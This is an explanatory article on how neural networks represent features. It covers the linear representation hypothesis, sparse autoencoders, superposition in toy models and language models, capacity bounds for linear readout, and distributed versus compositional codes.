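# Kinds of features in neural networks: sparse directions, superposition, distributed codes, manifolds and circuits

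## What a feature is, and how kinds of feature can differ

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which training sets from examples. No programmer writes the resulting procedure, so a network can perform a task well without anyone knowing how. Interpretability researchers try to work this out. Those in the field's mechanistic branch split the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test those guesses.

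Researchers usually call the parts they hope to find in a neural network *features*. A vision network might have a feature for curved edges, and a language model might have one for text in Arabic. Much of the field assumes that a trained network represents each such concept as a direction in the space of its internal values, with only a few directions active on any one input. This assumption has been useful, but it does not fit everything. Some concepts need several dimensions, some information cannot be recovered by any simple readout, and some knowledge may be stored in the network's connections without ever appearing as a direction. Researchers do not know how much of what networks learn falls outside the standard picture, and the answer depends partly on the definition of a feature, which they have not agreed on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al.,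 2025), a review with twenty-nine authors, lists the unclear nature of features among the most significant open questions in the subject.

### Neurons, activations and the residual stream

An artificial neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Many neurons side by side make a layer, and each layer feeds the next. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. We can treat this list as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, and so talk about directions, angles and distances.

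A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations change with every input. Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program and the activations to the memory the program works on. Someone who reverse engineers a compiled program has to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one holds. Features are the network's counterpart of those variables. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can understand a network by going through its behaviour case by case. Researchers look for features because a description in terms of parts can be short enough to understand.

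Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are ordinary layers of neurons, work on each position separately.

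The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weights to compensate, and get a network with identical behaviour but different coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the lack of a privileged basis. Inside an MLP, the ReLU or its equivalent acts on each coordinate separately, which somewhat encourages features to align with single neurons. They often don't align, however. For example, one neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity is an observation, and that superposition (storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal) is only one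 possible explanation of it.

### Four ways of looking inside

If single neurons are not the right parts, researchers need a way to find and test other directions. One way is to use a probe, a simple and usually linear model trained to predict a chosen property from the activations. Given thousands of activation vectors *x* with labels such as "French" and "not French", training finds a direction *w* and a threshold such that the score *w*·*x* separates the two groups. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it, because a probe picks up correlations.

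Steering and ablation are interventions, so they can provide evidence about whether a network uses a feature. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of some direction to the activations while the network runs and observes how the output changes. In ablation, the researcher sets a neuron to zero or to its average value, or removes a direction *v* of length 1 from the activation vector *x* by replacing *x* with *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v*. If the output changes as expected from the direction's supposed meaning, this strengthens the evidence for that meaning.

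Probes need someone to name the concept beforehand. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not, which is a large part of its appeal. It is a small auxiliary network with two layers that takes an activation vector *x*, turns it into a much longer list *f* of mostly zeros, and rebuilds *x* from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of *f* goes with one column of W_dec, and these columns are the directions in the autoencoder's dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues call the dictionary elements "latents", since "feature" already has too many meanings. In its common form the training objective is to minimise

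‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error, and the other penalises the activity of the latents. λ sets their relative weight. Some versions drop the activity penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents. With the penalty, the dictionary directions need a fixed length, say 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions long.

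Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the activation vector is (3, 4) and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with all constants at zero and λ = 0.1. The autoencoder can rebuild the vector exactly from the first two directions, with activations 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. It can also do so from the diagonal direction alone, with activation 5, for a lower loss of 0.5. The loss is lowest when that single latent's activation is slightly smaller, at 4.95. This adds a squared error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, for a total of 0.4975.

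This calculation doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does with the vector. Even if later layers read the two coordinates separately, one as colour and one as shape, an autoencoder with this dictionary would still use the diagonal. So an SAE finds a compact description of the activations, but showing that the network's own computation uses the same directions requires further evidence.

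### The linear representation hypothesis

SAEs assume that there are directions to find. The usual name for that assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues state it with a formula. Each feature *i* has a direction Wᵢ, and when several features are active with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Sharkey and colleagues break the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: combining concepts means adding their vectors, and a stronger presence of a concept means a longer vector. Some researchers propose a further criterion, that a linear function of the activations should recover the strength of each concept with only a small error. An early version of the hypothesis also took every feature to be one-dimensional, but later work refuted this and the current version omits it.

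The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as one would expect if royalty and gender each had a direction. The hypothesis requires only the last step, from "dog, strength 2" to a vector, to be linear. The earlier steps can be nonlinear. For example, whether a photograph contains a dog is a highly nonlinear function of its pixels.

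There are reasons to expect networks to represent features linearly. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, whereas any other format would need more layers to decode. If the neuron's weights match a template, this sum also rises as the input fits the template better, which gives a graded response without extra machinery. Separate directions for separate properties may also help a network generalise to combinations that were not in its training data. Elhage and colleagues present these as arguments about convenience, and they allow that nonlinear representations are possible but call them "generally inefficient".

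They also concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. A code that looks nonlinear for one choice of features may be linear for a stranger choice. Without an independent definition of "feature", a defender of the hypothesis can therefore always make a counterexample fit by choosing different features.

### Rival definitions and the loop counter

A loop counter is a good test for any definition of a feature. A program that has to repeat an operation ten times keeps a counter, which goes up by one on each pass and stops the loop at ten. The counter has a simple, exact job, but it corresponds to nothing in the data that the program is processing. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) asks what interpretability research would make of such a variable inside a network. His counter would exist within one pass through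 the layers and track how often the network had applied some internal step. A feature for "third item in a list" is different because it describes the text, and he believes researchers have observed that kind. He does not claim that anyone has found the purely internal kind in a transformer, but he argues that ruling it out would take a strong argument that transformers can only do shallow computation.

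The counter is an odd case for Olah's comparison with software. It is one of the most ordinary variables in real programs, but it is hard to fit under most of the proposed definitions of a feature.

The loosest of these definitions counts any function of the input as a feature. The counter qualifies only because everything inside a deterministic network is a function of the input. If the loop runs at the same pace on every input, the counter's value at a given layer never varies, but it is still a constant function of the input. Olah objects that the definition does not distinguish a car detector from a detector for "car and cat", which looks like an arbitrary mixture of two things.

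A stricter definition requires a feature to be a property of the input that people can understand, such as redness, a dog's snout or the plural. Researchers mostly use the word this way in practice. This definition excludes the counter, which is not a property of the input. It also excludes properties that people don't understand. Elhage and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that no human yet understands, and it would be strange to deny that this was a feature. The features they list also include neurons in language models that help to produce particular words, which are easier to describe as actions than as properties of anything the model has read.

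One can instead define a feature as a direction in activation space, which can be measured. Whether the counter is a feature then depends on how the network stores the count. It is a feature if the count grows along a line, but not if the network stores it as a position around a circle or as a pattern across many neurons that no single line captures, even though the counter does the same job in every case. The definition is also far too broad by itself, since a space contains infinitely many directions and most of them mean nothing. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also require the direction to tie together the diverse manifestations of one entity or property, and they hold that a network that forms such directions has a basic kind of conceptual understanding. This requirement picks out the interesting directions but again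 excludes the counter, since a counter has no manifestations in the world. Smith calls the direction an "atom" and reserves "feature" for whatever it stands for, so that nobody accidentally assumes that every atom stands for something simple.

Elhage and colleagues tentatively define features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The definition assumes that polysemantic neurons result from crowding, and that with enough room each feature would get its own neuron. It works for AlphaFold and for the "car and cat" mixture, though they admit it is slightly circular. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, add the practical objection that nobody knows when a network is sufficiently large. Read literally, the definition excludes the counter, because it covers only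 properties of the input. Olah's looser wording, which speaks only of the things a network would ideally dedicate a neuron to, might include it. But a much larger network might not need to loop, if it had room to lay out every repetition separately or to look the answer up. The hypothetical larger network, which is supposed to reveal the features of the network under study, would then lack the counter even though the counter is a working part of the network under study.

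Finally, one can define features as the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, meaning the variables one would need to write the algorithm down. This definition easily includes the counter, actions, uninterpretable chemistry and anything else that has a function in the computation. But one has to know the algorithm to identify the features, and the algorithm is what researchers are trying to discover. There may also be no single clean algorithm. Even small networks are hard to understand. A small transformer trained to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) used a method based on Fourier transforms rather than carrying digits as a person might, and Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this only in retrospect. Hardly anyone can claim to have identified the true primitives of a large language model. Olah favours a less demanding definition in the same spirit,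 that features are whatever "independent units" a representation decomposes into, but it is vaguer as a result.

Learning theory uses the word in yet another sense. Many theorists work with kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two inputs look to a network. Depending on the school, the features are either the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights or the main independent patterns (eigenfunctions) of the last layer's kernel. A network "learns features" if its kernel changes during training, whether or not the features are useful or mean anything to humans. Göring and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, once with the true labels and once with the labels shuffled at random. A kernel-based measure of the amount of feature learning did not distinguish the two runs.

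No definition on this list is both easy to apply and right about the counter. It is probably best to use "feature" broadly, for any unit of description of what a network represents or computes, and to say each time which kind of unit is meant.

### The weak hypothesis, the strong one, and monosemanticity

The term "linear representation hypothesis" is also used loosely. Smith distinguishes a weak reading, that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong reading, that they represent all of them, or "the vast majority", that way. People tend to conflate the two.

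Smith considered the weak hypothesis well supported, and Sharkey and colleagues cite the evidence for it: linear probes work, steering works, and SAEs find latents that appear to make sense. Smith has since narrowed his claim slightly, conceding that the uncontroversial part is that one can often find examples of linear representation, and that "many" was something of a leap. The evidence from probes, steering and SAEs does little to support the strong hypothesis, because a method that searches for directions will find those that exist but reveal little about anything represented in another form. Sharkey and colleagues also report that some studies have shown the strong hypothesis to be false for some models.

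The strong hypothesis usually comes with a separate assumption that every direction the network uses has one meaning, which a person can grasp by looking at the direction in isolation. Smith calls this the monosemanticity assumption. It is logically independent of whether the network stores everything along directions. A network might do so while many of those directions held things like loop counters, which make sense only to someone who understands the surrounding program. Every unit in a network could also have a clear human meaning even if the storage format were more complicated than a direction.

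Smith has two worries about monosemanticity apart from the counter. The first is that "one meaning" is much less clear than it sounds. *Dog* could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. If *greyhound* is a simple concept too, it is unclear whether the network should have a direction for each or one direction with variations. The second worry is that a direction may not have a fixed meaning across contexts. Smith used SAEs to study how small language models from the Pythia family handle relative clauses, and found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But the examples that most strongly activated these latents over the whole dataset suggested something narrower. Someone who labelled the latents from their top examples, as is normal, would have missed their role in the grammar circuit.

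If both the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity held, a long enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the network. This matters for safety because one proposal has been to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous, and an incomplete or inaccurate list could miss a dangerous one. The weak hypothesis is enough for a researcher who only wants to find some examples of worrying behaviour, and Smith, who worked on SAEs himself, did not think his argument counted against doing that.

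In 2024 Smith argued that the strong versions were probably untrue. He later judged that he had been too cautious, and that a better title for the essay would have said outright that the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. The argument he had come to regard as fatal is a regress: if a model understands a concept by activating the feature for that concept, we still have to explain how the feature understands it. Saying that a network recognises Arabic "with its Arabic feature" describes the format of the answer but not how the network arrived at it, which could be by a simple check for Arabic letters or could involve grammar as well. The explanation eventually has to reach machinery that performs the task without containing a further label for it, such as knowledge that shows only in what the network does.

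The regress counts against the idea that a list of meaningful directions would explain a network, but it does not show that any particular variable is stored in some format other than a direction. Smith aims it at versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. He finds the claim about format alone more defensible, though he doubts that too. Settling the format question requires actual cases of a mechanism that plainly does something but that nobody can usefully describe in terms of directions. Even then, Smith has remarked, people can rescue the hypothesis by making their definition of "feature" vaguer.

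### Questions that sort features

Since "is it a feature?" has no agreed answer, it helps to ask narrower questions that do have answers, at least in principle.

- *Does it need one dimension or several?* The strength of a sentiment fits on a line. The months of the year do not fit well, because December should sit next to January, and a circle does that job better.
- *Is it active rarely or often?* Most text is not in Arabic, so a feature for Arabic is silent nearly all the time. Something like the position of a word in its passage applies to every token. An SAE has a built-in preference for the rare kind.
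- *Can a linear readout recover it?* Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no facts as the coordinates of a point in a plane. A line can separate the points by either fact. No line separates the points where the two facts agree, (0, 0) and (1, 1), from the points where they differ, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The information is all there, and a linear probe for agreement still fails.
- *Does it sit in the activations or in the weights?* SAEs and probes examine what passes through the network on a given input. The mechanisms that transform it are in the weights, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has paid them little attention.
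- *Does the network use it, or is it merely present?* Activations carry a great deal of information about the input that plays no part in producing the output. Probes do not distinguish the two cases. Steering and ablation can, with some care.

The answers combine fairly freely. For example, the months could be represented as twelve evenly spaced points on a circle in the residual stream. This feature would be two-dimensional, and rarely active because most text does not mention months. It would also be linearly readable, because each point lies further along its own direction than any other point does, so a linear probe can pick out each month. Someone who ran only the probes would report twelve separate directions and would not notice that they all lie in one plane, in calendar order. Probing alone also cannot show whether the network uses the circle, for example to work out which month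 comes two after November.

A single piece of knowledge can also differ in these ways from one part of the network to another. A fact might be stored in the weights of an MLP, where it has no activation and so no frequency of activation, and then appear as a direction in the residual stream on the few inputs that require it. A later layer might convert that direction into a code that no linear probe can read. The loop counter could be one-dimensional, active on every input, linearly readable and essential to the computation, yet mean nothing to a person who saw only the text.

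## Sparse directions and superposition

A layer of a large language model typically has thousands of dimensions, yet the model seems to distinguish far more concepts than that. A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* directions at right angles to one another. If every concept has its own direction, many of the directions must overlap, and reading off one concept will also pick up a little of the others. This arrangement, called superposition, is only worthwhile if the overlap does less damage than leaving some concepts out. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied this trade-off in a network small enough to analyse completely.

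### The toy model

The toy model starts from a known list of features. Its input *x* is a list of *n* feature strengths (not an activation vector, as *x* was above). Each strength is zero with probability *S*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the rest. A value of *S* near 1 means that the features are sparse, i.e. rarely active. The model squeezes the list into *d* dimensions, with *d* smaller than *n*, and tries to rebuild it:

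h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction for feature *i*. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of *h* with every one of these directions, so the model uses the same direction to write a feature and to read it. Before the ReLU, the reading for feature *i* is

‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the signal, the sum is interference from other features, and bᵢ is an adjustable constant called the bias. Training minimises the average of

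Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature *i* costs.

Without the ReLU, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of representing an extra feature. The best linear model therefore gives each of the *d* most important features its own dimension and drops the rest, however sparse they are.

With the ReLU, the number of features a model represents depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues trained models with twenty features and five dimensions, in which each feature was 70% as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the ReLU model behaved like the linear one and kept five features. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, usually in antipodal pairs, which point in exactly opposite directions. At higher sparsity, the most important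 features shared dimensions too.

Very sparse inputs rarely contain more than one active feature. When only one is active, interference falls only on features that should read zero. A negative overlap produces a negative false reading, which the ReLU alone sets to zero. A slightly negative bias removes small positive readings as well.

### From dropping a feature to storing it

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The model can keep only the first feature (W = [1, 0]), keep only the second (W = [0, 1]), or store both as an antipodal pair (W = [1, −1]). In the third case, a positive *h* represents the first feature and a negative *h* represents the second.

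The comparison is easiest if each feature is either 0 or 1, with probability *p* of being 1. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, work through this version. The antipodal code fails only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p². Now suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has a lower importance *I*. Dropping the second costs Ip on average, and sharing costs (1 + I)p². Sharing is better when

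p < I / (1 + I)

For equally important features the threshold is one half. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, it has to be active less than about 9% of the time to earn its place. (These figures assume that a dropped feature reads as zero. If the bias fills in its average instead, the threshold for equal features falls to one third.)

At the threshold the two losses cross, so the best solution jumps from one code to the other instead of changing gradually. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the features' frequency from always active to active 1% of the time, training ten models at each setting. Sharp borders separated the settings where models dropped the second feature, had it share a dimension or gave it its own, much as the calculation predicted. According to Shi and colleagues, Tom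 McGrath calculated that without a bias, two important and frequently active features can instead both end up with weights near 0.71, so that the model stores a blend it cannot separate.

Superposition itself comes in several arrangements. To measure them, Elhage and colleagues define the share of a dimension that a feature gets as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a member of an antipodal pair scores ½. In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions, including ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles and ⅖ for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that such tidy geometry was partly peculiar to their model. That seems right, since Shi and colleagues describe a related model with a quadratic objective that tends to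 form one large shared block instead. Correlations between features change the shapes too.

### The pentagon

With five equally important features, two dimensions and each feature active 5% of the time, training produces a regular pentagon. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and lie 72° apart, numbered in order around the circle. If neighbours 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, then *h* = W₁ + W₂, and reading along direction 1 gives

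1 + cos 72° = 1.31

The mathematician Lionel Levine uses this example in *Math for AI Safety* (2026). The excess of 0.31 is interference from feature 2, and a bias of −0.31 corrects it. The bias also removes the false output of 0.31 for feature 1 when only feature 2 is active. But it lowers the output for a feature active alone from 1 to 0.69. The table gives the outputs after the bias and the ReLU. Outputs 4 and 5 are zero in every row.

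| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the model misses both active features and reports one that is absent, because W₁ + W₃ points exactly along direction 2, with length 0.62. A better readout would not help, because feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 produces the same point. Such errors are tolerable because two or more of the five features are active on only about 2% of inputs.

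Longer directions can make up for the shrinkage. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, a feature active alone at full strength has an output of about 1, and its neighbours' outputs are zero. However, two neighbours active together at full strength then have outputs of about 1.4 each, and a feature active alone at half strength has an output of only 0.27. Elhage and colleagues' trained pentagons showed a compromise of this kind, with a slightly negative bias and longer vectors.

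### How many features fit

The number of directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension if any two may overlap by up to some small ε. But the pentagon shows that room for the directions is not enough, because different combinations of features must also map to different points.

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of rebuilding sparse lists from a small number of measurements, supplies a sufficient condition. As Levine states it, the matrix W must roughly preserve the length of sparse lists:

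(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

This has to hold, with δ below 1/√2, for every *x* with at most 2*k* non-zero entries. The limit is 2*k* because two lists with *k* active features each can differ in up to 2*k* entries, and if W mapped their difference to zero, both lists would produce the same point. The pentagon fails the condition for *k* = 2, because W₁ + W₃ − 0.62W₂ = 0. When the condition holds, one can recover any list with up to *k* active features exactly by finding the list with the smallest total absolute strength among those that produce the same point. Random directions almost always satisfy the condition once *d* exceeds some constant times *k* log(*n*/*k*).

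A neuron does not run a search like that. It takes a weighted sum. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore separate the claim that activations are sums of feature directions from the further criterion of linear accessibility: for each feature, the dot product of the activations with some fixed vector must give the feature's strength to within ε. They prove that if linear access must work for every combination of up to *k* active features, then a number of dimensions on the order of

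k² log n

is enough, and at least on the order of

(k² / log k) · log(n/k)

is necessary.

The square comes from interference adding up. To keep the total error below ε, each of the *k* active features may contribute only about ε/k. Random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so making the overlaps *k* times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The harder part of the proof shows that no other arrangement does much better. Garg and colleagues put the dot product of every reading vector with every writing vector into an *n*-by-*n* table. The diagonal entries must be near 1, and the table's rank (its number of independent rows) is at most *d*. If *d* is too small, the off-diagonal entries cannot all be close to zero. Garg and colleagues then use a counting argument to show that some feature's reading picks up more than ε/k from each of at least 2*k* others. At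 least *k* of those push the reading in the same direction, and an input that activates exactly those *k* causes too large an error.

Ignoring constant factors, for a million features with ten active at once, the search-based formula gives about 115 dimensions, while the two formulas for linear access give about 500 and 1,400. With twenty active features, the first figure roughly doubles, the second nearly triples and the third quadruples. The number of stored features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Requiring linear access therefore allows a great deal of superposition and mainly restricts how many features can be active together.

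Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function to the readout does not improve the lower bound, whereas the ReLU was decisive in the toy model. Much of the discrepancy arises because the readout is required to work on every combination of active features. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study when the non-zero outputs of the toy model's own formula are exactly the active features, for features that are either 0 or 1. In the worst case the limit is around √d active features, which agrees with the quadratic requirement on d. If the features are active independently at random, the limit rises to around d/log n, but success is then very likely rather than certain.

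In the bias they use for random inputs, one part sets the threshold halfway between the readings for "absent" and "present", and the other subtracts the average interference. One of their examples has fifty features in 25 dimensions, with an overlap of either +1/7 or −1/7 between every pair of directions. Their worst-case theorem guarantees recovery here when any three features are active, but not when any four are. In the example they plot, the formula still identifies all six active features.

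Features in real text are not independent. An article about surgery will activate many medical features together, and these may be the ones whose directions overlap. So language models presumably fall somewhere between the two cases, and neither theorem gives their capacity.

### Writing and reading directions

The toy model writes and reads each feature along the same direction. Nothing requires this. For accurate linear reading, a feature's reading vector has to be nearly orthogonal to the *writing* vectors of the other features, and Garg and colleagues prove that this leaves room for some strange geometry. A four-dimensional example based on their construction has two features:

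| Feature | Writing vector | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

Each reading vector has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's writing vector and 0 with the other's, so linear reading recovers both features exactly. Yet each feature's writing and reading vectors are about 84° apart, and the two features' writing vectors are only about 26° apart. The large third and fourth coordinates create these angles without affecting any reading. In high dimensions, the same construction works for exponentially many features, with a small error.

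"The direction of a feature" can therefore be ambiguous. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder weights correspond to reading vectors and the decoder weights to writing vectors, and Garg and colleagues point out that researchers have been unsure which of them is the true direction. In the example, steering by adding feature 1's reading vector to the activations would raise the reading for feature 1 by 10, but it would also raise the reading for feature 2 by 9. So a probe direction that detects a concept perfectly could still be poor for steering.

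The geometry depends on long vectors. If the writing and reading vectors must both have length close to 1 and the error is small, then each feature's two vectors nearly coincide, and different features are nearly orthogonal. The theorem only removes a reason for assuming that the two directions match, and how far apart they are in a trained network has to be measured.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

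Superposition forces neurons to respond to several features, but polysemantic neurons can also arise when there is plenty of room.

The simplest reason a neuron responds to more than one feature is rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere. For this reason, Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition based on feature directions instead of neurons. It requires that the directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover the features.

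Accidents of training can also make several features share a neuron. Shi and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who studied networks wide enough to give every feature its own direction. Random starting weights in such networks can leave several features closest to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there.

Some calculations also mix their inputs for good reason. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

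xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and approximating the squares with ReLU neurons. Some of these neurons will respond when either *x* or *y* is large, which looks polysemantic to anyone testing one input at a time. Yet the problem has only two dimensions, and nothing is crowded.

Finally, a neuron may track a single concept that the researcher does not recognise. A neuron that tracks the entropy of a gas would respond both to heating and to the mixing of two gases, two events that might seem unrelated to someone who had not studied thermodynamics.

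If the features are merely rotated, a suitable rotation will give each one its own axis. No rotation can do that for features in superposition, because there are more features than axes. To demonstrate superposition, one has to show that more features than dimensions can be recovered. Finding polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, isn't enough. Superposition doesn't require such neurons either, since it can occur in the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special significance.

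### Evidence from language models

In the toy model, researchers know the features because they chose them. With a trained language model, they have only the activations and must infer both the feature directions and how strongly each feature is active. Levine notes that the guarantees of compressed sensing do not cover this problem because they require the directions to be known. In practice, researchers try to solve it with sparse autoencoders.

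*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to apply SAEs to a large model. Until then it was unclear whether the method would work beyond small models. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. Others responded to abstract concepts such as errors in code, and many responded to the same concept in several languages. Changing the strength of a latent could steer the model's output in a way that matched the latent's label.

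The largest dictionary's 34 million latents are not a count of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, because Templeton and colleagues chose the dictionary sizes in advance. About 65% of those latents never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle dictionary and 2% in the smallest. That leaves about 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary, still far more than the number of dimensions in any ordinary layer. But an SAE can divide one feature among several latents, so the surplus alone does not prove superposition. The researchers called their set of features incomplete and said they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations.

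Interpretable latents now look like weaker evidence than they did in 2024. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Successful steering shows that a direction affects the output, but not how many such directions the network uses.

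For 300 active latents, the squared term in the capacity bounds is 90,000, well above the thousands of dimensions in a typical layer. The comparison is rough, because the constants in the bounds are unknown and latents may not match the network's own features. If it is approximately right, though, a model like this cannot linearly read every combination of 300 features, and must depend on the combinations it cannot read being rare.

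Some other evidence does not rely on large SAEs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite word-embedding research that found that the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly a sum of vectors for its meanings. The vector for "tie", for example, has one component close to words about clothing and another close to words about competition results. They also cite observations that some weight matrices in language models such as GPT-2 resemble the evenly spread arrangements that suit superposition. Other evidence concerns how errors shrink as models grow. In one regime of the toy model, a geometric argument predicts that the loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues judge that fits to real language models support a connection between superposition and this fall in loss, but that nobody has established the mechanism.

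This evidence makes some superposition in language models likely, though its extent is unknown. The argument that models need superposition because there are more concepts than dimensions assumes that each concept has its own direction. A network that built its concepts from a smaller set of reusable parts could represent just as many concepts with fewer directions and less overlap.

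## Distributed codes built from shared parts

Thirty colours and thirty shapes make 900 kinds of coloured shape. A network could give each kind its own direction, or it could use sixty directions, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two at a time. The second arrangement is a distributed code, because the network represents each coloured shape with more than one direction and uses each direction for many coloured shapes. It is also compositional, because the directions stand for reusable parts.

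### Codes for coloured shapes

In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that people use "distributed" for two strategies that have little in common. He borrows examples that Thorpe devised for neuroscience in 1989, in which each neuron is either on or off. The main codes for three colours and three shapes work as follows.

Three shapes in three colours make nine possible objects. A local code has nine neurons, one for each object, and a red square turns on exactly one of them. A compositional code has six neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a red square turns on two. In a dense code, each object has a binary number, which takes four neurons to represent. Olah counts the dense code as the most extreme form of superposition because it stores more objects than it has neurons.

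| Code | Neurons for 3 × 3 | Neurons for 30 × 30 | Can a weighted sum pick out "red"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 9 | 900 | Yes |
| Compositional | 6 | 60 | Yes |
| Dense | 4 | 10 | Usually not |

Thorpe also described a mixed code, in which neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. The features are still colours and shapes, but the colours share neurons with one another, and so do the shapes.

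The local code usually needs more neurons, but it gives the next layer more flexibility. A single neuron reading it can respond to red squares and blue circles while ignoring red circles and blue squares, which no single neuron can do with the compositional code. A neuron reading the compositional code adds its weights for an object's color and shape, so its inputs for a red square and a blue circle have the same total as its inputs for a red circle and a blue square. If the first two inputs both exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must as well.

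The compositional code is better for generalisation. Whatever a later layer learns about red from red squares applies immediately to red triangles, whereas in the local code red squares and red triangles share no neurons.

These codes are hard to tell apart with a linear probe. A probe for "red" succeeds on the local code by giving equal weight to the three neurons for red objects. Olah thinks a network with this code still has no "red" feature.

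### Why composition and superposition compete

Ten on-off neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 situations. If features can occur in any combination, *n* features produce 2ⁿ situations, so ten neurons can represent only ten features. If only one feature occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 1,024 features, although reading them takes a nonlinear step. If at most two features are active together, the limit is 44, because 44 features have 991 combinations with zero, one or two active, and 45 have 1,036. These are upper limits, and a practical readout would recover fewer features.

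This is why Olah says the two strategies compete. Composition uses the available patterns for combinations of a few features, while superposition uses them for more features that rarely combine. Composition gives distributed codes good generalisation and superposition gives them high capacity, although people often credit distributed codes in general with both.

The two can still coexist when composition is limited. No object in the example is both red and blue, so the six-neuron code uses only nine of its 64 patterns. Thorpe's mixed code takes advantage of the unused patterns.

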